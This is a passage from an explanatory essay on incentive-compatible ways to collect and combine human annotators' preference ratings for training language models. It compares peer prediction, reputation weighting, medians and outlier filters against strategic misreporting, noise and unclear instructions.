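The scheme fails when opinions are polarised, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose A is brief, B is long and C is in between, and that 80% of people like longer replies. Dana is one of the 20% who like brief ones. Eli will probably say that B beats C, and Fay that C beats A. Dana now loses 1.2 on average by honestly reporting a preference for A, and earns 1.2 by falsely reporting a preference for B. The payment would reward the minority for hiding its opinion, much as the simple bonus does.

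The scheme also assumes that people care only about their pay. If each unit is worth 10 cents, Dana's honest answer in the first example earns 8 cents more than the false one. Anyone who values a biased chatbot at more than 8 cents per label would still lie.

Another version, Bayesian truth serum, asks people to predict everyone's answers as well as give their own, and pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. An opinion held by 20% of people can therefore pay well if everyone expected 10%. The usual proofs that peer prediction rewards honesty assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this assumption the biggest barrier to using the method, and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences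 in belief.

Most payment schemes make honesty the best choice on average, but a contractor who gets a bonus only for an exceptional score may prefer a risky lie to an honest report that reliably earns a moderate score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing scheme naturally avoided this problem without strong assumptions. They designed one for two-way choices in which honesty gives a better chance than lying of reaching any given score.

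Many payment schemes don't address annotators who misreport to influence the result. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators by their self-consistency and rewarding good work, and Liu, Cai and colleagues tie bonuses to items with known answers. Both schemes target effort, so a careful annotator with an agenda would still be rewarded.

### Giving more weight to annotators with a good record

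Developers who can check answers later can reward people with influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app that asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is right. Each driver reports a probability. The app combines the reports in a weighted average and uses the result to train its language model. Road sensors later show which statement was right, and the app adjusts each driver's weight.

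Under a well-designed penalty, people do best by reporting what they really believe. With a squared-error penalty, for example, a driver who thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Exaggerating would therefore reduce the driver's influence in later rounds.

Hao and Duan prove that drivers report truthfully under their rule. They also prove that the app's total extra error, compared with always following the most accurate driver, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the limit on the average extra error per round. With a median or the usual statistical estimates of reliability, they prove, the extra error per round can stay the same however many rounds there are. For example, if two of three drivers are always wrong, the median is always wrong too, even if the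 third driver is always right.

The proof assumes that drivers want lasting influence or pay. A resident who instead wants to keep traffic off one street could build up a good record with honest reports and then use it to give a single lie more weight. The method also needs a fact to check reports against. No sensor can show whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle, and if the developer used the majority's answer as the truth, people who disagreed would steadily lose their vote. Conitzer and colleagues point out that unequal weights also violate a normal democratic standard, that swapping two people's ballots should not change the result.

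### The cost of choosing the wrong remedy

Suppose that 20% of students report that the grant information is worth 10 to them and 80% report −1. The average is 1.2, so a developer who uses averages includes the information. The median is −1, so a developer who uses medians leaves it out. The 20% may be telling the truth, or they may value it at only 1 and be exaggerating. The true average value per student is then as follows:

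| Rule | If the 20% are sincere | If the 20% are exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| Average (include it) | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Median (leave it out) | 0 | 0 |

Using the median by mistake loses 1.2, and using the average by mistake loses 0.6. With these figures, the developer should prefer the median only if it thinks the chance that the 20% are exaggerating is above two-thirds. Other figures would give a different threshold, and the calculation assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's. But it shows why a mere suspicion of lying is a poor reason to adopt a rule that ignores how much people care.

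A less obvious drawback of removing outliers is that it can give annotators a reason to lie. Suppose the developer drops any rating more than 3 points from the median and averages the rest. Two people give a response 6, and a third honestly thinks it deserves 2. The developer drops the 2, and the average is 6. If the third person reports 3 instead, the rating stays in and the average falls to 5, which is closer to their honest rating. Even when nobody is lying, filters can change many results, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they removed inconsistent annotators.

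Some of these remedies also help against noise, so a developer who mistakes carelessness for strategy may still benefit. If four people rate a response 7 and a fifth carelessly clicks 0, the average is 5.6 but the median is 7. When errors are small and everyone makes them, though, the median wastes information. If those errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more ratings than the average to be equally precise.

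| Remedy | Strategic misreporting | Noise | Conflicting instructions or hidden context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | Stops exaggeration of a single rating | Resists a few wild answers | Favours the more common instructions or need |
| One annotator chosen at random | Removes the gain from lying | Leaves the error rate unchanged | Keeps each side's share but does not explain the split |
| Peer prediction | Works only if the payment exceeds the stake | Encourages effort | May pay the minority to conform |
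| Weights based on checked accuracy | Deters people who want lasting influence | Reduces the effect of careless people | Cannot settle matters of taste |
| Removing outliers | Encourages lies just inside the cut-off | Removes some careless answers | Removes the rarer instructions or need |

None of the remedies in the table fixes faulty instructions or supplies missing context. A strategyproof rule gives people no reason to misstate their answer to the question as they understood it. But annotators who read "helpful" in different ways will still honestly answer different questions, and the developer will combine their answers without knowing that the questions differed.

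Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. Clarifying a guide or recording what annotators wanted takes time, but does little harm if the real problem is strategy. A developer who has kept the original ratings can also replace a median with an average later. But if the developer paid annotators to agree, the labels may never have contained their own opinions, and changing the rule later won't recover them.
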